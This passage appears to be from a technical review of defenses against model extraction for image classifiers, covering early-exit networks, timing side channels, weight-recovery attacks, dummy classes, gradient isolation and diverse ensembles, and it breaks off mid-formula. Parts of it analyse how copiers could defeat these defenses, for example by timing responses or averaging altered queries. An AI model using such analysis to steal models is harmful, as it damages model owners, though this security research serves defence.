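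Engineers normally add early exits to save computing time. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, under which the network stops at the first exit whose highest class probability reaches a threshold, so easy images leave earlier than hard ones. DNF keeps this rule but trains the exits so that unfamiliar images leave early, with answers based on crude features, while familiar images go on to layers whose features better distinguish the classes.

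### The opposite losses

The owner starts with a trained victim, called the *backbone*, freezes its weights and trains only the exits. The CIFAR-10 victim, a 34-layer residual network, gets four exits with 100,440 weights in total, about 0.5% of the backbone's 20 million. Training them takes 66 seconds. It also requires unfamiliar images, which Luan and colleagues generate with a GAN trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They label each image with the class the first exit predicts.

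Two quantities appear in the training loss. *Entropy* measures how undecided an answer is. Write $V^{(i)}_j(x)$ for the probability that exit $i$ gives to class $j$:

$$H\big(V^{(i)}(x)\big)=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}V^{(i)}_j(x)\,\log V^{(i)}_j(x)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes have the same. For ten classes the maximum is about 2.30. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

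$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If $A$ and $B$ are independent, the mutual information between them is zero. If half the images show cats and half show dogs, and a feature always tells them apart, the mutual information between the feature and the class is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Let $X$ be the images, $Y$ their labels and $Z_i$ the features from which exit $i$ computes its answer. Set $s_i=-1$ for every exit before the last and $s_N=+1$ for the last. The loss on training images is

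$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[I(X;Z_i)-I(Z_i;Y)+\alpha_i s_i H\big(V^{(i)}(X)\big)\Big]$$

and the loss on synthetic images has the same terms with every sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[I(Z_i;Y)-I(X;Z_i)-\alpha_i s_i H\big(V^{(i)}(X)\big)\Big]$$

The owner minimizes the sum of the two, which has these effects:

| Quantity | On training images | On synthetic images |
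|---|---|---|
| $I(X;Z_i)$, what the features keep of the image | Falls, so the features drop irrelevant detail | Rises, so the features keep irrelevant detail |
| $I(Z_i;Y)$, what the features reveal about the label | Rises, so the answer is accurate | Falls, so the answer is unreliable |
| Entropy at the earlier exits | Rises, so the image continues | Falls, so the image leaves |
| Entropy at the last exit | Falls, so the answer is confident | Rises, so the answer is vague |

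Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so Luan and colleagues substitute a bound. They replace $I(Z_i;Y)$ with the ordinary classification loss and $I(X;Z_i)$ with a KL divergence between the features and random noise. On training images, the substitute is an upper bound on the true mutual-information terms, so minimizing it limits them too. On synthetic images, the signs are reversed, which makes the substitute a lower bound, and minimizing it guarantees nothing about the true terms. The loss for synthetic images is therefore a heuristic, and its effectiveness has to be tested experimentally.

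In effect, this loss pushes each exit away from the first exit's label, while the entropy term pushes the earlier exits to be confident, so an exit can satisfy both by confidently predicting a different class.

### Two queries through three exits

Suppose a victim model has three exits and three classes. The thresholds are 0.90 at exit 1 and 0.94 at exit 2, and exit 3 classifies every input that reaches it. A customer sends a photograph of a cat, and a copier sends a synthetic image. The probabilities below are invented and listed in the order cat, dog, frog.

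| Exit | Threshold | Customer's photograph | Copier's synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20: continues | 0.04, 0.03, 0.93: leaves |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.80, 0.17, 0.03: continues | |
| 3 | none | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01: leaves | |

For the photograph, the entropy of the prediction falls from 1.05 at exit 1 to 0.58 and then 0.15, and the customer receives a confident "cat". For the synthetic image, the entropy is already only 0.30 at exit 1, so the network stops there and returns "frog". If the full network would have given that image 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for frog, the copier trains on an answer that misrepresents the full network.

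The exits also make the victim's outputs change abruptly. If the copier slightly alters the synthetic image and the top probability at exit 1 drops to 0.89, the image continues past that exit and may be labeled a cat. This abrupt change ruins DFME's gradient estimate. DNF also adds fresh random noise to the exits' features at each query, which has a similar effect. Luan and colleagues don't measure how much of the protection comes from misleading labels and how much from ruined gradients.

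### Clone accuracy, victim accuracy and speed

These are the clone accuracies under DFME with soft labels, next to those for MeCo:

| Dataset | Clone architecture | MeCo | DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.68% | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 46.53% | 46.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 61.38% | 47.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 29.57% | 18.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 12.18% | 10.82% |
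| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121 | 10.79% | 6.75% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18 | 23.29% | 10.21% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 85.07% | 55.97% |

Luan and colleagues write that DNF consistently surpasses the best earlier defense, but a ResNet-18 clone of the CIFAR-10 victim scores 2.2 points higher against DNF than against MeCo. That gap is about the size of the variation between runs, so the two defenses are best treated as equal in that test. DNF has a clear advantage if the copier can choose the architecture, since the best clone reaches 53.91% against DNF and 61.38% against MeCo. DNF also does much better on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

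MeCo's first author is also a joint first author of DNF, and the DNF paper's CIFAR figures for MeCo and the undefended victim are identical to those in the MeCo paper. Luan and colleagues cite ACT, which is also by MeCo's first author, but leave it out of the comparison. Against a ResNet-18 clone, ACT did better than DNF on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100.

The figure of 53.91% also depends on the settings. Luan and colleagues tried six alternatives, changing the thresholds, the weight of the synthetic-image loss or the weight of the entropy term, and the clone scored higher every time, between 56.31% and 58.71%. None of these changes breaks the defense, but an owner who tunes it less carefully should expect the clone to score a few points above 53.91%.

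Victim accuracy falls only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.91% to 94.34%, and rises on CIFAR-100, from 76.71% to 78.73%. Accuracy can rise because an early exit can return a correct answer that later layers would have changed to a wrong one. Luan and colleagues measure only accuracy, not how much the defense changes the returned probabilities, which Wang and colleagues did measure for MeCo. The exit rule must affect these probabilities, because any answer from an early exit has a top probability of at least 0.90. A customer who uses the probabilities to find doubtful cases will therefore get doubtful-looking answers only from the last exit.

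Unlike MeCo, DNF makes the victim faster. In the CIFAR-10 timing test, the undefended victim took 10.12 seconds and MeCo took 10.36. DNF took 6.42 seconds on honest queries and 5.41 on attack queries. The advertised twofold speed-up is about right for attack queries, but honest queries run about 1.6 times as fast as on the undefended victim.

### The effect of the unfamiliar training images

Early exits alone give little protection. When Luan and colleagues left out the loss on synthetic images, the ResNet-18 clone reached 78.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.36% for an undefended victim. Adding that loss lowered clone accuracy by another 25 points, so most of DNF's effect comes from training on these unfamiliar images.

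The choice of those images seems to matter much less. Luan and colleagues compared three sets on a 200-class version of ImageNet, in a test where the copier sent real photographs. The clone of the undefended victim reached 73.35%. The clone of the victim defended with DNF reached 55.51% when the owner had trained on photographed house numbers, 56.03% with indoor scenes and 59.71% with GAN images. House numbers look nothing like the copier's photographs, so the exits evidently learned something more general than how to recognize one kind of unfamiliar picture. The same comparison would be useful for data-free extraction, where the copier's generator keeps changing its images in response to the victim's answers.

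*Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to a related problem, making a model work on one kind of data and fail on another. There, the model's owner knows which data it should fail on, whereas a defender against extraction has to guess.

### Where the queries leave

DNF is supposed to send attack queries out early and honest ones out late. Luan and colleagues support this with the figure that 54.93% of attack queries leave at the first exit (54.90% in their appendix table). The full table gives a more mixed picture:

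| Exit | Honest queries | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.41% | 54.90% |
| 2 | 33.78% | 0.84% |
| 3 | 52.91% | 9.10% |
| 4 | 6.39% | 26.32% |
| 5 (original classifier) | 1.51% | 8.84% |

The exits separate honest queries from attack queries, but not in the intended order. About 8% of honest queries reach the last two exits, compared with 35% of attack queries. If the exits are numbered from 1 to 5, the average exit is 2.6 for honest queries and 2.3 for attack queries, which explains why DNF is only slightly faster on attack queries.

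Honest queries probably exit early because of the training loss. Its classification term trains every exit to be accurate on training images, which makes the exits confident, while its entropy term trains the earlier exits to be less confident. The entropy term has a weight of only 0.1, so the classification term probably has the stronger effect.

What the copier learns from the other 45% of attack queries matters more. Luan and colleagues argue that it learns little from an image that gets past the first exit, because such an image is hard to classify and very unlike the training data. They add that the loss on synthetic images also weakens the later exits' answers.

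The argument is weaker for the last two exits. Exit 4 sits after the backbone's last block, so its features are as good as those of the undefended victim, and only the small classifier on top can make the answer misleading. Exit 5 is the victim's original classifier, which the owner apparently freezes with the rest of the backbone. If so, 8.84% of attack queries, or about 1.8 million out of 20 million, get exactly the answer that an undefended victim would give, though the copier receives these mixed with many misleading ones. Luan and colleagues don't report training separate clones on the answers from each exit, which could have settled the matter.

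### Telling the exits apart by response time

An attacker who could recognize the misleading answers could discard them. Early exits save time, and response time is easy to measure, so it might reveal which exit answered. Luan and colleagues assume that attackers can't tell which exit was used.

In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) sent many images to networks with two to six exits and clustered the response times. They inferred the number of exits from the number of clusters, and the exit each image had used from the cluster it fell in. With one model per graphics processor, this method identified the exit almost 100% of the time. With four models sharing each processor, average accuracy fell to between 71% and 99.7%, depending on the network and dataset. Tian and colleagues achieved accuracy above 99% with six exits, both on a graphics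 processor and inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data from the machine's operator.

In Tian and colleagues' experiment the observer was the cloud host, who can time each query precisely. A copier on the internet has to deal with network delays. Li and colleagues handle these by repeating each query and averaging. If neighbouring exits differ by $\Delta$ milliseconds and the delay has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, telling them apart with 95% confidence takes

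$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

measurements at each exit. With a difference of 3 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 3, eight measurements are enough. With a standard deviation of 10, it takes 86, which would be unaffordable for an attack that already needs 20 million queries. DNF's random noise adds a complication, because the same image may leave at different exits on different tries. On the other hand, the copier doesn't need to know the exact exit. It would help just to discard the fastest answers, most of which come from exit 1, and train on the rest. Luan and colleagues didn't give their attackers response times, so the effect of this on clone accuracy is unknown.

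An operator can hide which exit an input took by holding back every answer until the full network would have finished. This is the simplest version of TimeGuard, a countermeasure that Li and colleagues propose. Customers would then wait as long as they do for an undefended victim, so DNF would no longer be faster for them. Equal timing may not be enough against an attacker on the same machine. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that times how the processor's matrix-multiplication unit powers up and down, and identifies the path more than 99% of the time even when both paths take equally long.

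Exits also affect the privacy of the training data. Li and colleagues found that networks with exits are generally less vulnerable to attacks that check whether an image was in the training set. But training images tend to leave earlier than others, so an attacker who knows which exit an image took can undo some of this protection. On one CIFAR-100 network, this knowledge raised the attack's success rate from 68% to 77%.

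### Does DNF hide the architecture?

Luan and colleagues also want to protect the network's architecture, which companies may use a lot of computing power to find. They test DNF against a 2024 method by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors for measuring the width of a model's last hidden layer, which is the number of features the model uses to compute its scores.

The last layer multiplies $h$ features by a matrix to produce one score per class. If $h$ is smaller than the number of classes, the scores can't all vary independently. With two features and three classes, for example, all score vectors lie on a single plane in three-dimensional space. The attacker stacks many score vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction. About $h$ of these values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the largest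 drop gives the width, $h$.

The victim was ViT-Large, an image classifier with 200 classes and exits of width 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160. Luan and colleagues sent it 300 images and found the largest drop at 137. Since no exit has that width, they conclude that DNF protects the architecture.

The test is too weak to support this. It has no undefended control, which would probably have "passed" as well, because ViT-Large normally has a final width of 1,024 and the method can't detect a width greater than the number of classes, which is 200. The test also uses very few queries. The five widths add up to 600, so 300 answers couldn't reveal all of them even to an attacker who knew which exit each answer came from. Mixing the answers of five different layers would be expected to give a wrong result, and an attacker who could sort them by response time might avoid this with a few thousand queries.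 Finally, the test covers only the widths of small classifiers that DNF itself added, while the valuable architecture is that of the backbone.

Luan and colleagues concede that DNF doesn't protect the entire architecture, but say that some protection remains because attackers can't match inputs to exits. The timing results undermine the second claim. They also show that exits can reveal some of the network's structure, since response times indicate how many exits there are and roughly how deep they are.

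### Defending against exact recovery of the weights

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) assume an attacker who already knows the architecture and wants the weights. The attacker uses *cryptanalytic extraction* to calculate the victim's weights almost exactly, so the copy agrees with the victim on every input. A clone, by contrast, only has to give similar answers on typical inputs, and its weights can be completely different from the victim's.

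The attack works on fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. The network's output is then made of flat pieces that meet at a crease wherever some neuron switches on or off. The change in slope across a crease depends only on the neuron that switches there. Take a network with two neurons:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1-x_2)$$

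At the point $(2,-1)$ the left-hand neuron's input is zero. If $x_1$ increases, this neuron switches on and the output has a slope of 4. If $x_1$ decreases, it stays off and the slope is 3, a difference of 1. In the direction of $x_2$ the two slopes are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The other neuron contributes equally to both slopes in each direction, so it cancels out and the attacker learns that the left-hand neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The attacker eventually recovers the whole network by repeating this for each neuron, working out the signs and moving on to the next layer.

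Kurian and Aysu make the neurons harder to tell apart by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{i}\|p_i-p_{i+1}\|^2$$

where $p_i$ contains the weights of neuron $i$. Suppose this changes the right-hand neuron to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.1x_1+1.9x_2)$. Its crease now lies close to the other one, and a step that crosses both gives differences of 2.1 and 3.9. The attacker gets a ratio of 1.86, when the true ratios are 2 and 1.73. Because the attack goes layer by layer, Kurian and Aysu argue that it is enough to protect the first layer. The penalty applies only during training, so the defense adds no computation at query time.

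They tested it on small networks that earlier researchers had extracted, some trained on MNIST and some on random data. The attack had recovered the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but it recovered none of the protected ones within 48 hours. The defense changed accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point.

The attack fails because of its stopping rule, which an informed attacker could change, so the result is less reassuring. The attack groups creases that give the same ratio and continues until it has as many groups as the layer has neurons. Some neurons in a protected network look alike, so the attack never finds enough groups and keeps searching. Kurian and Aysu illustrate the defense with two identical neurons and call the recovered ratio incorrect, but their own formula gives the correct ratio in that case. The attacker could replace the pair with a single neuron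 without loss. Neurons that are merely similar are a real obstacle, because merging them introduces errors that grow in later layers. Kurian and Aysu make this argument but don't test how accurate the resulting copy would be, and they acknowledge that the defense doesn't improve theoretical security.

This defense should not hinder someone training a clone, because the penalty leaves the victim's answers accurate and distillation needs only those answers. Kurian and Aysu report no clone accuracies. MeCo and DNF might well interfere with exact recovery, which depends on precise differences between neighbouring answers, but their papers report tests only against clones and, for DNF, the width measurement. For now, exact recovery threatens much smaller models than cloning does. The largest network in Kurian and Aysu's experiments has about 100,000 weights, 200 times fewer than DNF's CIFAR-10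 victim, and they note that nobody has yet demonstrated the attack on convolutional networks, the type used in most of the experiments on clones.

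## Dummy classes, isolation of stealing queries, and diverse ensembles

MeCo protects a victim by adding noise to every query, and DNF does so by letting unfamiliar images leave the network early. A defender can also change the classifier's answers so that they are accurate on the kinds of images customers send and misleading on others. A classifier has to answer every possible input, and almost all possible inputs look nothing like the training data, so the owner can alter most of the answers without customers noticing.

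### Dummy classes

A *dummy class* is an extra class that the owner adds in training and that matches no real-world category. A class's *decision region* is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to it. A dummy class takes inputs that would otherwise fall in the real classes' decision regions, which changes the boundaries of those regions.

*Beowulf* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to model extraction. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Beowulf adds adversarial dummy classes during training to reshape the victim's decision boundaries, which lowers the clone's fidelity. The survey doesn't give clone accuracies or explain how Beowulf makes its dummy data, so the following example illustrates dummy classes in general, not Beowulf's procedure.

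Suppose each input is a point $(x_1,x_2)$ on a plane. The victim model labels points to the left of the vertical line $x_1=0$ "cat" and points to the right of it "dog". Customers' inputs fill the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so half are cats and half are dogs. The owner then adds a dummy class that covers the upper right of the plane, where $x_1>0$ and $x_2>3$, and returns "cat" whenever the dummy class scores highest. A copier who has never seen a customer's input sends four queries that lie above the square, then fits the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the points labeled "cat" and those labeled "dog".

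| Query | Answer without the dummy class | Answer with the dummy class |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | cat | cat |
| (1, 2) | dog | dog |
| (−1, 4) | cat | cat |
| (1, 4) | dog | cat |

Without the dummy class, the copier finds the line $x_1=0$, and the clone classifies every customer's input correctly. When the dummy class is added, the copier's best line becomes $x_2=x_1+2$. The whole square lies on the "dog" side of that line, so the clone's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The victim still classifies every customer's input correctly because the dummy region doesn't touch the square.

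The defense works because four queries are too few to reveal that the victim's boundary now has a corner. If the copier adds one query at (−1, 0), on the edge of the customers' square, the victim labels it "cat", the line moves to $x_2=2x_1+1$ and the clone's accuracy rises to 75%. A more flexible clone with hundreds of queries could learn both the corner and the real boundary. A dummy region therefore increases the number of queries needed to copy the model, but the increase is smallest for a copier who has some real data.

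The defense also depends heavily on what the operator returns when a dummy class wins. If the operator returns "dummy", the copier can discard the answer and learns not to query that part of the input space. If the operator returns the best real class instead, the answer at (1, 4) may well be "dog" again, and the dummy class misleads the copier only if training has also changed the ranking of the real classes. Returning a fixed real class, as in the example, avoids both problems, but a copier who knows the rule can look for the places where it applies.

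Some defenses against adversarial examples use a similar rule. They pair each real class with a dummy class and treat a prediction of the dummy class as a prediction of its partner. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that standard attacks fail against these defenses because they push an image out of its true class and into the paired dummy class, which still counts as correct. DAWA instead optimizes for pushing the image out of both classes at once. The attack doesn't carry over directly to model extraction, because a copier has a different goal, but it suggests that experimenters should test dummy-class defenses against attackers who know the dummy classes are there.

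### Isolation and Induction

In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) leave the victim's classes unchanged and add two terms to its training loss. The defense, InI for short, is named after these terms. Both use a stand-in clone that the defender can inspect fully.

The isolation term concerns the direction in which an answer pushes the clone's weights. Write $y$ for the true label as a list of probabilities (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest), $\tilde y$ for the victim's answer, and $G$ for the matrix that describes how the logarithms of the clone's probabilities change with its weights. A clone training on the true label would move along $y^{T}G$. A clone training on the victim's answer moves along $\tilde y^{T}G$. The victim learns to make these directions differ, by minimizing their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right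 angles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\cos(\tilde y^{T}G,\;y^{T}G)\big]$$

Suppose an untrained clone sees a photograph of a cat and gives cat, dog and frog a probability of one third each. For simplicity, this example considers only the clone's logits, which training pushes in the direction of the target minus the clone's current answer. The true label gives a push of (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). If the victim answers 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, the push is (0.27, −0.13, −0.13), which is weaker but in the same direction, so its cosine with the true label's push is 1. If the victim answers 0.6, 0.4, 0, the push is (0.27, 0.07, −0.33) and the cosine falls to 0.76. Cat is the top class in both answers, but training on the second also slightly raises the clone's logit for dog.

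Guo and colleagues compute this term on the training images themselves, which puts it in direct conflict with accuracy. A confident correct answer equals the true label, and its cosine is 1, the worst possible score. They did find that the gradients of their objectives often oppose each other, and they handle this with PCGrad, a method that removes from one gradient $g_i$ the part that works against another, $g_j$:

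$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

For example, if $g_i=(1,0)$ and $g_j=(-1,1)$, the corrected $g_i$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_j$ and so no longer points partly against it.

The induction term concerns unfamiliar images, which the defender takes from another dataset. On these, the victim minimizes the KL divergence between the clone's answer and its own, plus a multiple $\beta$ of the size of the clone's gradient:

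$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}+\beta\,\|\nabla_{\theta_C}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}\|,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ood}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C(x)\,\|\,V(x))\big]$$

The defender makes the victim's answers to unfamiliar images more like the stand-in clone's because the clone in the main experiments is an untrained network. If the victim answers those images as the clone does, the copier learns nothing about the task from its answers. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which concerns models for graphs of linked items, also gives the defender an auxiliary set of unfamiliar data and aims for uninformative answers to attack queries.

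All of this happens in training. InI isolates gradients, and the operator deploys a single ordinary network. InI does not inspect queries, although *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes it as a method that "dynamically isolates suspicious queries".

### How well InI resists real images

Guo and colleagues tested InI against two data-based attacks, Knockoff Nets and JBDA. For Knockoff Nets, the copier sent up to 50,000 images from a related public dataset. FashionMNIST, one of the four tasks, contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The victim is an 18-layer residual network throughout, and the arrows show the change from the undefended victim to InI.

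| Victim's task | Copier's images | Clone accuracy, soft labels | Clone accuracy, hard labels | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 99.39% → 89.02% | 98.84% → 95.90% | 99.46% → 99.40% |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits | 71.58% → 20.12% | 57.95% → 10.82% | 93.89% → 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.55% → 69.54% | 69.60% → 60.33% | 94.71% → 94.32% |
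| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.89% → 9.71% | 27.44% → 22.01% | 76.63% → 75.50% |

The fall from 50.89% to 9.71% on CIFAR-100 overstates the protection, because a copier who receives probabilities can always keep only the top class and reach 22.01%. When the victim was a VGG-16 network, another common image classifier, soft-label clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.35% to 15.17%, but the hard-label clone reached 66.36%. InI evidently distorts the probabilities far more than it changes the top class, so a drop of 16 points describes its protection of that victim more accurately than the soft-label drop of 67.

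FashionMNIST looks like a clear success in the table. The defender's auxiliary images there were handwritten Japanese characters, however, and the copier queried with handwritten letters and digits, so the defender had trained on much the same sort of picture as the copier used. JBDA gives a very different result. Starting from 150 real pictures of clothing, it copied the undefended victim to 71.09% accuracy with soft labels and the InI victim to 70.81%. A copier who can collect 150 real images would therefore hardly notice the defense. Guo and colleagues attribute the weakness to the queries, which stay close to the training images they grew from. (JBDA copies CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 too poorly to be a useful test.)

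Using the isolation and induction terms together lowers the clone's accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, isolation alone lowered it to 75.21% and induction alone to 78.35%. Those reductions add up to about five and a half points, while the full method achieved a reduction of ten. Without the gradient-size part of the induction term, the clone reached 74.59%, so that part accounts for half of the full effect.

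InI does not increase the time needed to answer a query, while the other defenses in the comparison multiplied it by 1.98 to 25.4. However, training with InI takes 12.15 times as long as usual, with ten passes through CIFAR-10 taking 1,892 seconds instead of 156. At those rates, the 150 passes that Guo and colleagues used would take about eight hours instead of 39 minutes. The longer training is a sensible trade for faster answers in a service that handles many queries.

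The stand-in clone is the least realistic part of the method because it stays untrained, while a real clone starts learning as soon as the attack begins. Guo and colleagues tried training the stand-in and the victim in turns against each other. With one choice of settings, the victim kept 94.66% accuracy, but a copier's clone reached 77.23%, barely below the undefended baseline. Another choice lowered the clone's accuracy to 40.40% but also lowered the victim's to 64.95%. Guo and colleagues call this approach almost unusable. They also didn't test an attacker who knows how InI works, and the hard-label results suggest such an attacker would have an easy start.

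### An ensemble that disagrees on unfamiliar inputs

A single network's answers usually change gradually as its input changes, which helps a copier fill in the gaps between queries. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) removes this advantage with a defense called EDM. It trains several models to agree on customers' images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, then uses different models to answer different queries.

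In the plane from the earlier example, let member A be the original victim and member B give the opposite answer everywhere above the square. If A answers the queries at (−1, 2) and (1, 4) and B answers the other two, the copier receives "cat" for both lower points and "dog" for both upper ones. The best line is now horizontal, at a height of 3. Both members still answer customers correctly, but the clone labels every customer's input "cat".

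To train the members, the owner combines the ordinary classification loss, averaged over all $N$ of them, with a *diversity loss* on an auxiliary set of unfamiliar images. Write $\tilde y_a$ for the probabilities that member $a$ gives to such an image:

$$\mathrm{DivLoss}=\log\sum_{1\le a<b\le N}\exp\big(\cos(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b)\big)$$

The owner wants to reduce the largest cosine between any two members, since a single pair with similar answers makes the ensemble more predictable. The formula is a smooth substitute for this maximum, which is hard to train on because the pair with the largest cosine can change suddenly. Two members with answers (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) have a cosine of 0.22, while identical answers have a cosine of 1. Probabilities are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0, and it reaches 0 only when two members put all their probability on different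 classes. Five members can all do this only if the task has at least five classes, and in a yes-or-no task at least two of any three members must resemble each other.

### The rule that picks a member

If the operator picked a member at random for each query, a copier could send the same image repeatedly and average the answers. EDM therefore computes the choice from the image with a *perceptual hash*, a function that should give the same number for two pictures that look alike. Kariyappa and colleagues build theirs from a small secret network trained on an unrelated task with $M$ classes, such as recognizing house numbers. Let $c(x)$ be the class that this network gives to the query, counted from 0, and $p(x)$ its probability. The hash splits each class into $m$ levels of confidence:

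$$H(x)=m\,c(x)+\left\lfloor\frac{M\,p(x)-1}{M-1}\,m\right\rfloor,\qquad \text{member}=1+\big(H(x)\bmod N\big)$$

They use $M=10$, $m=2$ and $N=5$. Suppose the secret network classifies a photograph of a frog as a 7 with probability 0.80. Then $H=14+1=15$ and member 1 answers. If an altered version of the photograph gets a 7 with probability 0.50, then $H=14$ and member 5 answers. Both members recognize frogs, so a customer sees no difference, but a copier's image gets quite different answers on either side of the 0.55 threshold.

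### How well the ensemble resists real images

Kariyappa and colleagues also allowed their Knockoff Nets copier 50,000 queries. The averaging column covers an attack they designed against their own defense.

| Victim's task | Copier's images | Clone accuracy, soft labels | Soft labels with averaging | Clone accuracy, hard labels | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 90.18% → 51.34% | 72.00% | 61.20% → 41.25% | 99.49% → 99.50% |
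| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 34.76% → 15.28% | 15.02% | 28.60% → 15.64% | 91.02% → 91.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.39% → 68.50% | 63.89% | 73.64% → 54.98% | 94.83% → 94.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.04% → 41.16% | 50.98% | 28.50% → 24.69% | 74.87% → 74.83% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 69.85% → 30.15% | 54.78% | 56.25% → 28.68% | 95.15% → 95.22% |

EDM still works when the copier uses only hard labels, an advantage over defenses that only disturb the probabilities. It barely changes the accuracy of answers to honest users. The protection comes mainly from training the models to disagree, since five ordinary models behind the same hash lowered the clone's accuracy only to 84.25% on CIFAR-10. The models also disagreed on the copier's images, which the owner had not trained on, so the disagreement extends to at least some new kinds of images. A larger clone and a doubled query budget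 helped the copier little on CIFAR-10.

In the averaging attack, the copier makes five altered versions of each image by rotating, stretching and recolouring it, sends them all, and trains the clone on the average answer. If the alterations are large enough for the versions to reach several members, averaging partly cancels out the members' disagreements. The copier doesn't need to know the hash. On CIFAR-100 the attack recovered about 83% of the accuracy that EDM had taken away, and on Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs in 17 classes, about 62%. On CIFAR-10 it backfired, perhaps because the alterations damaged the images more than the averaging helped. Kariyappa and colleagues emphasize that the clone is still less accurate than one copied from an undefended victim, and that the attack needs five times as many queries. But the total is only 250,000 queries, and EDM provides little security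 on CIFAR-100 if simple averaging removes most of its effect.

JBDA again gets around the defense on tasks where the attack works against an undefended victim. On FashionMNIST with soft labels, its clone reached 73.28% accuracy without the defense and 72.34% with EDM.

The choice of query images matters just as much for Knockoff Nets. The original MNIST test of EDM used clothing images as queries and found a 39-point reduction in clone accuracy. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with handwritten letters, the clone reached 98.90%, compared with 99.39% for an undefended victim. They also used a larger network, so the images may not explain the whole change, but someone copying a digit classifier would more naturally choose letters than clothing. On CIFAR-10, where both papers used the same query images, their clone of the EDM victim reached 72.30%, a drop of seven points, compared with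 the seventeen that Kariyappa and colleagues had found. InI defended slightly better in the same test, with a clone accuracy of 69.54%, though EDM beat InI on CIFAR-100 with hard labels.

EDM multiplies training computation and storage by the number of members. Guo and colleagues measured a training time 8.69 times that of an undefended model. For a single query, the operator runs one member and the small hash network, which adds about 2.5% to the computation on CIFAR-10. But services usually process queries in batches, and the images in a batch may need different members. In the official code, every member then processes the batch, so a five-member ensemble needs about five times the computation of a single model. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest keeping each member on its own machine and sending every query to the right one, which would suit a large data centre better than a small operator.

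### Copiers without real data

The two papers do not test InI or EDM against a generator-based attack, and JBDA is not a substitute because it starts from real images. The way the defenses work still gives some idea of what such an attack would face.

EDM looks vulnerable to DFME because its hash is designed to send almost identical images to the same ensemble member. That member's outputs change smoothly, so most of DFME's gradient estimates should match those for an undefended victim. EDM then has to rely on the clone's difficulty in learning a function pieced together from five models, and DFME's budget of 20 million queries is 400 times the budget used in the EDM experiments.

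InI doesn't disturb the gradient estimates either, since it returns the same answer each time. Its uninformative answers would slow the clone's training at first, but they are also easy to match. Once the clone matches them, the generator's search for disagreement would tend to push it towards inputs on which the victim is still confident, and these may well resemble customers' images.

Returning the dummy label openly could even help DFMS-HL, whose generator learns from the clone. A copier could give the clone the same dummy class, train it to recognize the dummy region, and penalize the generator for producing images there. The generator would then learn to avoid the region that the owner built to mislead the clone.

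## Training against a simulated copier

InI trains the victim against a stand-in clone that never learns. Other defenses include the copier's learning in the victim's training loss. The defender trains a clone on the victim's answers, measures how well it performs, and adds a penalty that grows as the clone improves.

### The nasty teacher

The idea grew out of research on distillation, where the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, proposed the *nasty teacher*, a network that classifies about as well as a normal one but harms students that learn from its soft labels. The owner trains an ordinary network $N$, freezes it, and then trains the nasty teacher $V$ with the loss

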